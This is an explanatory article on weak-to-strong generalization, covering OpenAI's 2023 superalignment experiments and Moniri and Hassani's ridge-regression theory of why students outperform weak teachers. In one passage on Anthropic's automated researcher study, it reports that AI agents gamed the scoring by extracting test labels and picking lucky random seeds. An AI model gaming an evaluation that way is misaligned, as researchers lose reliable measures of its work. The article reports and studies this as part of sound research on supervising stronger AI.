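# Moniri and Hassani's theory of why strong students surpass weak teachers

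## OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments and the question they left open

In weak-to-strong generalization, a machine learning model trained only on a weaker model's imperfect labels makes fewer errors than the weaker model does. Researchers call the weaker model the teacher and the stronger one the student. A team at OpenAI demonstrated the effect in large language models in 2023, while looking for a way to study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but could only partly explain it. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) studied the cause mathematically, using three kinds of model simple enough to allow proofs about what a student learns from its teacher.

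OpenAI called the supervision problem superalignment. Developers steer chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. But a more capable system might write a million lines of intricate code, and no reviewer could reliably say whether that code is safe to run. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had no such system to experiment on, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

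### The 2023 experiments

The procedure starts with language models that have been pre-trained to predict text but not trained on the task. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a small model, the teacher, on half of a dataset with true labels. The teacher then labelled the other half, and the researchers fine-tuned a large model on those labels alone. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels and used its score as the ceiling for the large model's performance.

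Their yardstick is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%, the student has closed half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues call some of the small models "GPT-2-level" to describe their ability. In their introduction, Moniri and Hassani mistakenly describe the teacher as GPT-2 itself, which was not one of the models used.

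With plain fine-tuning, students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different margins. On 22 language datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions on topics from ethics to sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best next move, students recovered close to 0% of the gap with the smallest teachers and more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Larger students recovered less of the gap on chess, and some students of very weak teachers played worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

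The poorest results came from reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This weakness is an important counterweight to the good results on language tasks, because reward models are the part of human-feedback training that is most important to get right for superalignment.

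### Why the student does not simply copy

Training pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data this should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. They explain the better outcome by suggesting that a large model already represents the task from pre-training, so the labels only need to draw out that representation. A theory would have to make this intuition precise by stating conditions that fit several observations.

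More training can hurt the student. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked raised PGR by 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 points in reward modelling, compared with training to the end. A real supervisor of a superhuman model would not have those labels. A legitimate alternative is to stop based on agreement with the teacher's labels, but on the language tasks this left the student 10 points short of the best stopping point.

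A change to the training target helped much more. Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which in effect replaces each teacher label with a blend:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's prediction rounds to "yes", which counts as 1. If α, the weight on the student's prediction, is 0.75, the maximum for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student towards its own prediction. For the smallest teacher and largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's summary places the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The rounding threshold helped by making exactly half of each batch a "yes", which relies on knowing that the answers are balanced. With smaller students,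 the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

Both techniques keep the student from fitting its labels too closely, which statisticians call regularization. Burns and colleagues also tried more standard forms of regularization, including stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout and low-rank updates, but found no significant improvement in preliminary, lightly tuned experiments. Moniri and Hassani cite the 2023 work as showing that regularizing the student is necessary. Its experiments support a weaker claim, since the chess and reward-modelling students trained without early stopping and still mostly beat their teachers, though on limited data and with few passes over it.

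How much a student improves on its teacher depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes as well as their number. In one test on science questions, Burns and colleagues gave the teacher a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce every error exactly. It barely improved on its teacher. When they scattered errors at random while keeping the teacher's accuracy the same, the student did far better than its labels. In another test, they wrote the teacher's prediction into each prompt, making it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. In the ordinary experiments, larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors than smaller ones did.

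Full fine-tuning adjusts the whole student network, including its features, the internal quantities it computes from an input. An alternative that takes less compute is to freeze the features and train only a linear head, a final layer that takes a weighted sum of them. Moniri and Hassani write that updating the features in the 2023 experiments produced "substantially stronger weak-to-strong gains" than training a head alone, and they give this as a motive for their work.

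The evidence is more mixed than that. On a subset of the language tasks, linear heads trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full fine-tuning, and fine-tuning also did better with teachers' labels. Fine-tuning on a teacher's labels improved the features too, since a linear head trained afterwards on true labels reached 78%. But students with a lower ceiling can still recover as large a share of the gap between teacher and ceiling, and Burns and colleagues call the trends with linear heads "qualitatively similar". In an image-recognition experiment where the students trained only linear heads, PGR was 58% and 42%. So features change in useful ways during fine-tuning and are worth studying, but students with frozen features can also beat their teachers comfortably.

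Burns and colleagues acknowledge two main differences between their set-up and human supervision, both of which probably make the results look better than they should. First, future models will have been trained to predict vast amounts of human writing, errors included, so imitating a human supervisor may be easy for them. The 2023 students had no such training in imitating small models. Second, the pre-training text already contained people answering questions much like the test questions, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text. The image experiment partly tested whether this second difference matters, because its students were pre-trained without class labels.

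### What came after

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team behind the paper, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into other research, according to Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power but never provided it, Fortune (2024) reported. By August, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who co-wrote the paper, had also left OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024).

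After OpenAI's team disbanded, EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, used the same experimental setup with a half-billion-parameter teacher and an eight-billion-parameter student. It found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of them, which was not enough to establish a benefit at that scale. Simple classifiers on the student's frozen features did worse than fine-tuning on many datasets. EleutherAI's researchers suggested reading the effect as regularization, because the data are evidence for the teacher's habits but the student starts with a stronger prior belief in the right answer.

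Work from late 2025 still used the same design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reused OpenAI's code and default settings with newer open models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on text that differed from their training data. Plain fine-tuning gave PGRs of about 11% and 30% for two pairs of models, and a new method with three teachers reached about 75% and 86%. For the first pair, the teacher scored 68.2% and the ceiling model 72.2%, so closing three quarters of the gap meant gaining only three points of accuracy. Several competing methods had negative PGRs, as low as −43%, meaning their students did worse than the teachers.

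In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving the problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike and Kirchner, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a small teacher, a four-billion-parameter student and a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to extract test labels or pick lucky random seeds. The best method also worked on new data, with PGRs of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Applying the agents' work to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, brought no significant gain. The high scores show how much of the gap can be closed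 on a given dataset, but a method that works on one model and fails on another is a good reason to want a theory of when students surpass their teachers.

### The simple models in Moniri and Hassani's theory

Behrad Moniri and Hamed Hassani, of the University of Pennsylvania, posted their paper in May 2025 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They saw two gaps in the existing theory. First, most of it left out explicit regularization, and an exception, work by Medvedev and colleagues on early stopping, assumed a teacher that was already optimally trained. So nobody had worked out how the teacher's regularization interacts with the student's. Second, earlier theory assumed that both models had frozen features and trained only a linear head.

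Moniri and Hassani study three settings. In the first, teacher and student are both ridge regressions, a standard form of linear prediction. In the second, the student's ridge penalty is lighter along a direction it learned in pre-training. In the third, teacher and student are small neural networks whose features change in a single training step, and the task has an easy part and a hard part.

Ridge regression needs some explanation, because two of the three settings rest on it. Each input x is a list of d numbers, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The true answer is a weighted sum of them plus random noise of variance σ²:

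y = β\*·x + noise

The vector β\* holds the true weights, or coefficients, and the model has to estimate them from n labelled examples. Ordinary least squares picks the β with the smallest average squared error on those examples. Ridge regression adds a charge for large coefficients and minimizes

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − β·xᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a single input whose squared values average 1, the ridge estimate is the least-squares estimate divided by 1 + λ, so a penalty of 0.25 shrinks a coefficient of 1 to 0.8. Shrinking is a trade. With too small a λ the model mistakes noise in its labels for signal, and with too large a λ it underrates effects that are real.

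Moniri and Hassani judge a model by its average squared error on fresh data. On a new input, an estimate β̂ misses by the noise plus (β\* − β̂)·x. These two parts are independent, so the test error comes to

σ² + ‖β̂ − β\*‖²

No model can remove σ². The rest of the error, called the excess error, is the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. The student outperforms the teacher when its estimated coefficients are closer to the true ones.

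Moniri and Hassani derive exact formulas for this distance in the proportional limit, where d, the teacher's sample size nt and the student's sample size ns all grow together, with d/nt approaching a constant γt and d/ns a constant γs. In this limit the teacher stays imperfect, but chance variation between datasets fades and the errors settle at values that can be calculated. If d stayed fixed while the number of examples grew, as in textbook statistics, the noise would average out and the teacher's estimate would converge to β\*, leaving no weak teacher to study. The formulas already fit simulations closely at d = 500. With 2,000 examples each for teacher and student, both ratios are 0.25; cutting the student to 416 examples raises γs to about 1.2. Moniri and Hassani call a student with γs above 1 over-parameterized, meaning that it has more input dimensions than labels. Such a student still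 has the same number of coefficients as its teacher, and when both use ridge regression they differ only in their data and their penalties.

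## A student that corrects a teacher with too little regularization

A ridge teacher with too small a penalty fits the noise in its training labels, and its coefficients come out too large. In Moniri and Hassani's first setting, a student can correct part of this error by shrinking the coefficients it learns, even though it never sees a true label. But no student in this setting can beat a teacher whose penalty was well chosen.

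Each of the d entries of the true coefficient vector β\* is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the vector's squared length is close to 1 and all directions are equally likely. The teacher fits a ridge regression with penalty λt to nt inputs with noisy true labels, which gives it coefficients β̂t. It then labels ns fresh inputs with its predictions β̂t·x, and the student fits a ridge regression with penalty λs to these inputs and labels. In most work on self-distillation, the teacher instead relabels its own training set, and the student also trains on true labels.

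Because β\* has squared length 1, a model that predicts zero for every input has an excess error of 1. Some of the teachers below have an excess error above 1, so they do worse than this model.

### Unlimited labels

Suppose the teacher labels so many inputs that ns is vastly larger than d. The student can then read off the teacher's coefficients exactly, and its penalty has only one effect:

β̂s = β̂t / (1 + λs)

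The student is a scaled-down copy of its teacher. When λs = 0, it is an exact copy and performs no better than the teacher, so any improvement must come from the scaling.

Take noise of variance σ² = 1, a teacher with four examples per input dimension (γt = 0.25) and no teacher penalty. The teacher's coefficients equal β\* plus an error whose squared length is σ²γt/(1 − γt) = 0.333. This error points in a direction unrelated to β\*, so it makes the vector longer: the teacher's coefficients have squared length 1.333, against 1 for the true ones. If the student keeps a fraction k of each coefficient, its excess error is

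0.333 k² + (1 − k)²

The first term is the teacher's noise, now smaller, and the second is the true signal the student has lost. At k = 1 the total is 0.333. The total is lowest at k = 0.75, or λs = 1/3, where the noise contributes 0.1875 and the lost signal 0.0625, for a total of 0.25. The student beats the teacher at every penalty λs between 0 and 1.

Shrinking helps only if the teacher overshoots. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example with a single number. The true value is 1, and the student halves its teacher's answer. A teacher that answers 2 produces a perfect student, while a teacher that correctly answers 1 produces a student that answers 0.5. In an appendix, they re-derive Moniri and Hassani's threshold in these terms, comparing the teacher error that the student filters out with the bias that its shrinking adds.

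The student's penalty, λs, cannot be chosen well from the teacher's labels alone. A penalty of zero always looks best on held-out inputs labelled by the teacher, because it makes the student copy the teacher most closely. Choosing a good λs requires some true labels or knowledge of the noise level. OpenAI's best stopping points similarly depended on true labels.

### The general formulas

With a limited number of labels the student no longer shrinks every direction equally. Although the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, a finite sample does not. With four examples per dimension, the sample variances along different directions range from about 0.25 to 2.25, following a distribution known as the Marchenko–Pastur law. Along a direction with sample variance s, ridge regression removes a share λ/(s + λ) of the coefficient, so it shrinks most where the sample varies least. The formulas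 need the average of 1/(s + λ) over all directions, which is

m(λ; γ) = [√((1 + γ + λ)² − 4γ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γλ)

Write mt1 for this average at the teacher's values λt and γt, and mt2 for the matching average of 1/(s + λ)², which is minus the derivative of m with respect to λ. Let ms1 and ms2 be the same quantities for the student. The teacher's excess error (Proposition 3 in the paper, a known result) is

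λt² mt2 + σ²γt (mt1 − λt mt2)

The first part is bias, the signal lost to shrinkage, and the second is variance, the noise that remains. A penalty of λt\* = σ²γt minimizes their sum. In the example, λt\* is 0.25, and using it lowers the teacher's excess error from 0.333 to 0.236.

The paper's Theorem 4 gives the student's error minus the teacher's:

Δ = (σ²γt − λt)(mt1 − λt mt2)(λs² ms2 − 2λs ms1) + λs² ms2 (1 − λt mt1)

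The student outperforms the teacher when Δ is negative. The proof treats each ridge fit as a matrix that shrinks the coefficients along the directions of its own sample. The student's matrix multiplies the teacher's, so the squared error contains averages over products of the two. Because the samples are independent and their directions are unrelated in high dimensions, the average of each product becomes a product of averages, which is why four numbers are enough.

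A little algebra makes the formula easier to read. Define

r = (σ²γt − λt) / √((1 + γt + λt)² − 4γt)

which measures how far the teacher's penalty falls short. Dividing Δ by 1 − λt mt1, which is positive, shows that the student wins exactly when

r > λs ms2 / (2ms1 − λs ms2)

The left side depends only on the teacher and the right side only on the student. The teacher's shortfall must exceed the right side, which is positive for every positive λs.

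Most of Theorem 5, which states when the student can outperform the teacher, follows directly. If λt is at or above λt\*, then r is zero or negative and the student never does. If the teacher has shrunk its coefficients too far, the student would have to enlarge them to improve on it, and a positive penalty cannot do that. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) proves a related result for kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge that can fit curves. It shows that if the student simply matches a biased teacher's predictions, no student penalty corrects the bias.

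If λt is below λt\* and the student has more labels than input dimensions (γs below 1), the hurdle is zero at λs = 0 and rises with λs. Such a student therefore beats any under-regularized teacher if the student's penalty is small enough. In the example, r is 1/3, and a student with γs = 0.25 beats the teacher for any λs below 0.75 and does best at about 0.24.

| Model (σ = 1, γt = 0.25) | Penalty | Excess error |
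|---|---|---|
| Teacher without a penalty | λt = 0 | 0.333 |
| Its best student, four labels per dimension | λs ≈ 0.24 | 0.263 |
| Its best student, unlimited labels | λs = 1/3 | 0.250 |
| Well-tuned teacher | λt = 0.25 | 0.236 |

By OpenAI's measure, the student with four labels per dimension recovers about 73% of the performance gap, if the ceiling is the same model fitted to the same number of true labels with the best penalty.

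### Why a well-tuned teacher is unbeatable here

The last row of the table is a limit for every possible student, because the tuned teacher is also the Bayes estimate. The Bayes estimate is the average of all possible coefficient vectors, weighted by their probability given the teacher's data and the distribution of β\*. When that distribution is a bell curve with variance 1/d and the noise also follows a bell curve, this average is exactly the ridge estimate with penalty σ²d/nt, which tends to σ²γt. No other estimate computed from the same data has a lower average squared error.

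The student's only source of information about β\* is the teacher's data. Its inputs are random and contain no information about the target, and its labels come from coefficients that the teacher computed from that data. Whatever the student does with them, the result is another estimate based on the same data. The same argument applies if the student is a huge neural network. To beat an optimally trained teacher, the student needs outside knowledge, such as information about the target from pre-training.

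It also explains why the student stays at 0.25 even with unlimited labels. The unpenalized teacher's noise is worst in the directions where its sample varied least, and a tuned ridge penalty on the teacher would shrink those directions most. Nothing in the student's training identifies those directions, so its penalty shrinks all directions equally. If the teacher's data is still available, refitting the teacher with a tuned penalty works better than training a student.

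Limits of this kind depend on what the teacher can represent. In random-feature ridge regression, where each model has a random, fixed first layer, a teacher with few features may be unable to express the target however well it is tuned. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that a properly regularized student in this setting can have a better scaling law than its teacher, meaning its error falls faster as resources grow.

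### Fewer labels than input dimensions

When γs is above 1, the student has too few labels to recover its teacher's coefficients. Without a penalty, it keeps only the part of β̂t that lies along the inputs it has seen, on average a share 1/γs of the squared length, and sets the rest to zero. If the teacher's excess error is L, the student's is

L/γs + (1 − 1/γs)

This is a weighted average of L and 1, where 1 is the error of always predicting zero. So an unpenalized student of this kind beats its teacher only if the teacher does worse than always predicting zero.

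A penalty can improve on that. For γs above 1 the hurdle starts at 1 when λs is near zero, falls to a minimum at λs = γs − 1, and climbs back toward 1 as λs grows. The student can therefore win only if

(σ²γt − λt) / √((1 + γt + λt)² − 4γt) > 1 / (4γs − 1 − 4√(γs² − γs))

As the teacher's penalty drops, the student first beats the teacher at the student penalty λs = γs − 1. The right side is close to 1/3 when γs is just above 1 and approaches 1 when labels are very scarce, so a student with few labels can improve only on a teacher that is badly under-regularized.

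Moniri and Hassani's preprint and NeurIPS paper both contain two errors in this condition, which they number (5). The inequality points the wrong way, and the sign before the inner square root is reversed. Their appendix has the inequality in the right direction but omits a factor of 4 before the root. Theorem 4 itself is correct, and a numerical example shows which version of the condition agrees with it.

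In this example, γt = 0.25, σ = 2 and γs = 1.2. The ideal teacher penalty is now λt\* = 1, and the hurdle reaches its minimum of about 0.54 at λs = 0.2. With λt = 0.05, r is about 1.14, well above that minimum. Theorem 4 gives an error of roughly 0.84 for the student and 1.13 for the teacher, although condition (5) as printed would imply that the student can't beat the teacher.

That teacher is so noisy that predicting zero would beat it, and a student with any penalty beats a teacher that noisy. This happens when λt is below about 0.10. When λt is between 0.10 and 0.33, the student beats the teacher only if its penalty is within a certain range. At λt = 0.3, for example, λs has to be between about 0.05 and 0.79, and with λs = 0.2 the improvement is small, from 0.70 to 0.68. When λt is between 0.33 and 1, the teacher is still under-regularized, but no student with so few labels can beat it.

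Moniri and Hassani attribute the lower end of the window to an over-parameterized student losing information and so needing more regularization to surpass its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, dispute that the loss is harmful in itself. Their teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, and neither has any penalty. The variances of the inputs fall off as a power law, 1, 2^−α, 3^−α and so on. A student with few labels then tends to keep the high-variance directions and lose the others, which can remove more of the teacher's error than of its signal.

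For α between 1 and 2, Moniri and Hassani find that the student outperforms the teacher whenever its number of labels is a fixed fraction of the number of dimensions, however small. For α from 2 up to about 2.4, it does so only above a critical fraction. With as many labels as dimensions, the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher and the gain disappears.

The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that when the inputs have equal variance in every direction, as Moniri and Hassani assume, the lost directions carry signal and error in the same proportion, and only an explicit penalty can help. In Moniri and Hassani's model, this holds for every teacher that does better than predicting zero. Whether losing information hurts therefore depends on the inputs, and real data rarely vary equally in all directions.

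### Simulations and the reach of the formulas

Moniri and Hassani tested Theorem 4 in simulations at d = 500 over a grid of teacher and student penalties, averaging ten trials. With 2,000 student labels and σ = 1, the region where the student outperforms the teacher ends at λt\*, in agreement with Theorem 5. With 416 labels and σ = 2, which is close to the case worked through above, the simulations show the window of student penalties for which the student outperforms the teacher.

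A student can also inherit double descent, in which a model's error rises to a peak and then falls again as its number of dimensions grows relative to its data. An unpenalized teacher's excess error, σ²γt/(1 − γt), grows without bound as γt approaches 1, where the teacher has just enough coefficients to fit every noisy label exactly. Past that point, the error falls again. Moniri and Hassani plotted the error of students with ten labels per dimension against γt and found a peak at γt = 1 for each student penalty they tried. Tuning the teacher's penalty to λt\* removed the peak from the student's curve, but at 15% of λt\* the curve still rose and fell. Extra regularization in the student therefore does not fully replace regularization in the teacher.

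The inputs probably don't have to follow a bell curve. Moniri and Hassani remark that a standard argument, which swaps one input distribution for another a piece at a time, should show that the limit of Δ depends only on the inputs' means and covariances, but they leave the details to future work. The remark does not extend to inputs with unequal variances, because those have different covariances, and Zeinalpour and Najafi's results show how much that difference can change the outcome.

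### What "strong" means in this setting

The student here is the same kind of model as its teacher and may even have less data. It is strong only because its penalty supplies regularization that its teacher lacked. This mechanism is real, and it fits the finding that early stopping helped OpenAI's students on some tasks. But it leaves out the large gap in capability between student and teacher that gave the effect its name in the original experiments.

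Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, include the student's size in their analysis. Training on different data would have produced a different teacher with different mistakes. Averaging the predictions of all the teachers that could have led to a given student cancels the mistakes peculiar to one teacher. Xu and colleagues prove that a student matching this average beats its teacher by exactly their misfit, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions.

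The shrinking student shows that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with unlimited labels, the best student's misfit equals its gain (0.333 − 0.25 = 0.083), but the student does not match the average over teachers. Anyone who knows the student and its penalty can multiply by 1 + λs to recover the one teacher it came from, so the average is that teacher itself.

Xu and colleagues also give a ridge example in which the student has a random first layer. As that layer grows much wider than the input, the student approaches the average over teachers, and its gain approaches B(1 − γ), where B is the variance of each teacher coefficient and γ is here the number of labels per input dimension, below 1. They conclude that a larger student makes weak-to-strong generalization easier to obtain. However, their assumptions keep the total squared length of the average teacher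 bounded while the noise adds B for every dimension, so in the limit the teacher's predictions are almost pure noise. The student beats the teacher by discarding some of that noise, but both do worse than predicting zero. This is the same case in which Moniri and Hassani's unpenalized student wins with too few labels, so the example is weak evidence about teachers whose predictions are useful.

Xu and colleagues' experiments with language models are more informative. They fine-tuned several copies of one small model on separate portions of the data and averaged their labels. On a dataset of product reviews, students trained on the averaged labels had a lower test loss than students of a single teacher, mainly because their variance was lower. This supports the idea that filtering out a teacher's accidental errors helps. But bias made up most of the students' error, and larger students improved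 mainly by reducing it. Shrinkage reduces variance while adding some bias, so it cannot by itself explain the larger students' gains.

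## A student whose pre-training already points toward the answer

A student can beat even a perfectly tuned ridge teacher if it has information about the target that the teacher's data did not contain. In Moniri and Hassani's second setting, this information is a direction the student learned in pre-training, and the student's penalty is much lighter along that direction.

The teacher is an ordinary ridge regression, as before. The student fits the teacher's labels ỹᵢ by weighted ridge regression, which minimizes

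(1/ns) Σ (ỹᵢ − β·xᵢ)² + λs‖Γ⁻¹β‖²

where Γ is a fixed d × d matrix. If Γ is the identity, this is plain ridge regression. If Γ stretches some direction, coefficients along that direction become cheap.

The same student is also a two-layer network without nonlinearities, f(x) = xᵀΓα. Its first layer, Γ, comes from pre-training and stays fixed. Training fits only the output weights α, with a plain ridge penalty. When the first layer amplifies a feature, the student needs only a small output weight to use it, so the penalty hardly affects that feature.

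Moniri and Hassani take Γ to be the identity plus a large "spike" along one learned direction, a unit vector v:

Γ = I + d·vvᵀ

The penalty is (1 + d)² times weaker along v than elsewhere, or about 250,000 times weaker at d = 500. In the limit, the penalty on coefficients along v vanishes, while the penalty on all others is unchanged. Moniri and Hassani say the factor d gives the two parts of Γ a similar overall size, but when v is a unit vector, the spike is √d times larger than the other part. Shrinking the spike by that factor would give the same limit.

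The alignment ζ is the correlation, from 0 to 1, between v and the true coefficient vector β\*. In high dimensions, a random direction has a correlation near 0 with β\*, so any fixed ζ above 0 means that v contains information about the target.

### What the learned direction is worth

Theorem 8 in the paper gives the student's error minus the teacher's as

Δ − ζ²ΔΓ

Here Δ is the difference for a plain ridge student, and

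ΔΓ = λs (1 − λt mt1) [2λt mt1 ms1 + λs ms2 (1 − λt mt1)]

The quantity λt mt1 is the average share of a coefficient that the teacher's penalty removes, so it lies between 0 and 1. ΔΓ is therefore never negative, which means a better direction never makes the student worse. In the proof, the weighted and plain penalties differ only along v, so the student's solution is the plain ridge solution plus a correction that exactly undoes the shrinkage along v. The student keeps the teacher's full coefficient in that direction and shrinks the rest.

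Take noise of variance 1, four examples per input dimension for both models (γt = γs = 0.25), and a teacher with the optimal penalty of 0.25. No plain ridge student can improve on this teacher. Its average shrinkage a = λt mt1 is 0.236, which for a tuned teacher is also its excess error. Writing A for λs ms1 and B for λs² ms2, the student's excess error is

a + (1 − a) [B − ζ²(2aA + (1 − a)B)]

At λs = 1, A is 0.531 and B is 0.299. With ζ = 0.89, the student's error is about 0.174, well below the teacher's 0.236.

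With perfect alignment, the student should ignore every other direction. As λs grows, A and B both approach 1 and the error falls to a², or about 0.056. About 0.180 of the teacher's error of 0.236 comes from spurious coefficients in directions unrelated to β\*, and the student removes all of it. The remaining 0.056 comes from the teacher's penalty, which shrinks the true coefficient vector to 0.764 of its length. The student already has the direction but learns the length and sign from the teacher, so it keeps this error.

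A teacher with no penalty would not cause this shortfall. Its excess error is 0.333, but its noise is spread over so many directions that almost none falls along v. A perfectly aligned student with a very large penalty would then recover β\* exactly. So the teacher with the lowest error isn't always the best one to learn from.

With imperfect alignment a very large penalty is risky, because part of β\* lies outside v and the student loses it. In the example, an unlimited penalty helps only if ζ is above 0.90. The best penalty rises with ζ:

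| Alignment ζ | Best student penalty λs | Student's excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.236 (same as teacher) |
| 0.68 | about 0.13 | 0.225 |
| 0.89 | about 0.8 | 0.173 |
| 0.98 | about 6.5 | 0.089 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.056 |

### How much alignment the student needs

Moniri and Hassani simulated the first four alignments in the table and plotted the student's error against its penalty. They set d = 500 and gave the teacher and student 2,000 examples each. The simulated errors, from a single run, closely match the formula. Moniri and Hassani note that the student never outperforms the teacher when ζ is small, but that this changes as ζ increases.

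Moniri and Hassani's theorem implies something slightly different when the student has more labels than input dimensions. For a small penalty, the benefit of the learned direction is proportional to λs, while the harm from shrinking everything else is proportional to λs². The benefit is larger when λs is small enough, so for any ζ above 0, some penalty lets the student beat a tuned teacher. However, for small ζ the largest possible gain is only about 0.032ζ⁴. At ζ = 0.1 that is three millionths, too small to see on a plot. Even at ζ = 0.68, the gain is 0.011 on a total test error of 1.236.

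A student with fewer labels than dimensions does face a threshold, because the learned direction has to make up for the part of the teacher's coefficients that the student loses. With γs = 1.2 and the same tuned teacher, the formula requires ζ above about 0.835.

Another set of simulations, averaged over ten runs, varied both penalties. Moniri and Hassani used ζ = 0.8 for a student with 2,000 labels and ζ = 0.88 for one with 416. In both cases, some students beat an over-regularized teacher, which is impossible with plain ridge regression. Judging by the formula, these gains can be small. If the teacher's penalty is 0.5, twice its best value, a student with ζ = 0.8, 2,000 labels and λs = 0.1 lowers the excess error from 0.263 to 0.258.

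The main limit of this result is that the useful direction is an assumption. Moniri and Hassani motivate the spike with earlier theory, in which training a network's first layer leaves a few strong directions that carry information about the target. But they take Γ as given and do not model how pre-training finds v or how much data it would need to reach a given ζ.

That matters because the larger gains require the student to start with a very good direction. The tuned teacher's coefficients have a correlation of √(1 − a), or 0.874, with β\*, so in the runs with ζ at 0.88 or above, the student starts with a better direction than its teacher ever learns. This may fairly describe a large language model with a small teacher, and it fits OpenAI's suggestion that the labels only draw out what the student already represents. It also means that the theorem, which describes the effect of the student's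 strength, assumes much of that strength from the start.

### Wide networks without pre-training

Random-feature networks, whose first layer is random and fixed, can also surpass an optimally trained teacher, and they need no pre-training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher with few units and a student with vastly more. The teacher is trained on unlimited true labels, so its output weights are the best possible for its units. Its errors come only from having too few units to express the target, so the Bayes argument for tuned ridge teachers doesn't apply.

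The student starts with all output weights at zero and fits the teacher's labels by gradient descent in very small steps. Its features split any function into components, and the student learns a component faster when its features vary more along that component. If that variance is ψ, after training time t the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of the teacher's component. At t = 5 it has learned 99% of a component with variance 1 but only 5% of one with variance 0.01.

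Suppose the true function lies entirely in the high-variance components. Then everything in the low-variance components of the teacher's output is error, and a student that stops training at the right time leaves most of it out. If the student keeps training, it learns those components too and eventually reproduces the teacher exactly. Early stopping acts like the weighted penalty, which also preserves some directions and suppresses the rest. In Moniri and Hassani's model, pre-training determines which direction is preserved, whereas in a wide random network this depends on the variances of the features.

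Medvedev and colleagues measure errors on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. They prove results for two kinds of network:

- In linear networks whose inputs have a few high-variance coordinates and many low-variance ones, with a target that depends only on the former, the student's error is at most of the order of the teacher's error squared, up to logarithmic factors. A teacher error of 0.01 would correspond to a student error of the order of 0.0001.
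- In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the student's error is at most of the order of the teacher's error to the power 1.49. The target is a polynomial on a sphere. This exponent relies on a Gaussian universality assumption, that the errors stay the same if one replaces the network's features with normally distributed ones. Without the assumption, they still prove that the ratio of student error to teacher error goes to zero as the teacher grows.

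In simulations with 16,384 student units and 16 to 256 teacher units, the fitted exponent for ReLU networks was 1.85, so the proven 1.49 looked too low. For linear networks, the fitted exponent was 2.03.

### Why squaring the error is the best possible

Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain. If the teacher's error is L, the student's error is at least

¼ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾L²

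The proof requires only that scaling down a trained model's outputs does not improve its fit to the labels it was trained on. Early-stopped gradient descent from zero meets this condition whatever the features are, and so does training with any convex penalty that is smallest at zero. A student with excellent pre-trained features is therefore subject to the same limit. If the teacher's error is 0.9, barely better than predicting zero, the student's is at least 0.65. A chain of students, each learning from the one before, has a slightly weaker limit of ¼L².

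The weighted ridge example comes close to this bound. When the teacher's error is 0.236, the exact bound is 0.047, and the perfectly aligned student has an error of 0.056, the square of the teacher's. The unpenalized teacher that produces a perfect student does not contradict the theorem. Scaling down that teacher's outputs would bring them closer to the truth, so it lacks the property the theorem requires.

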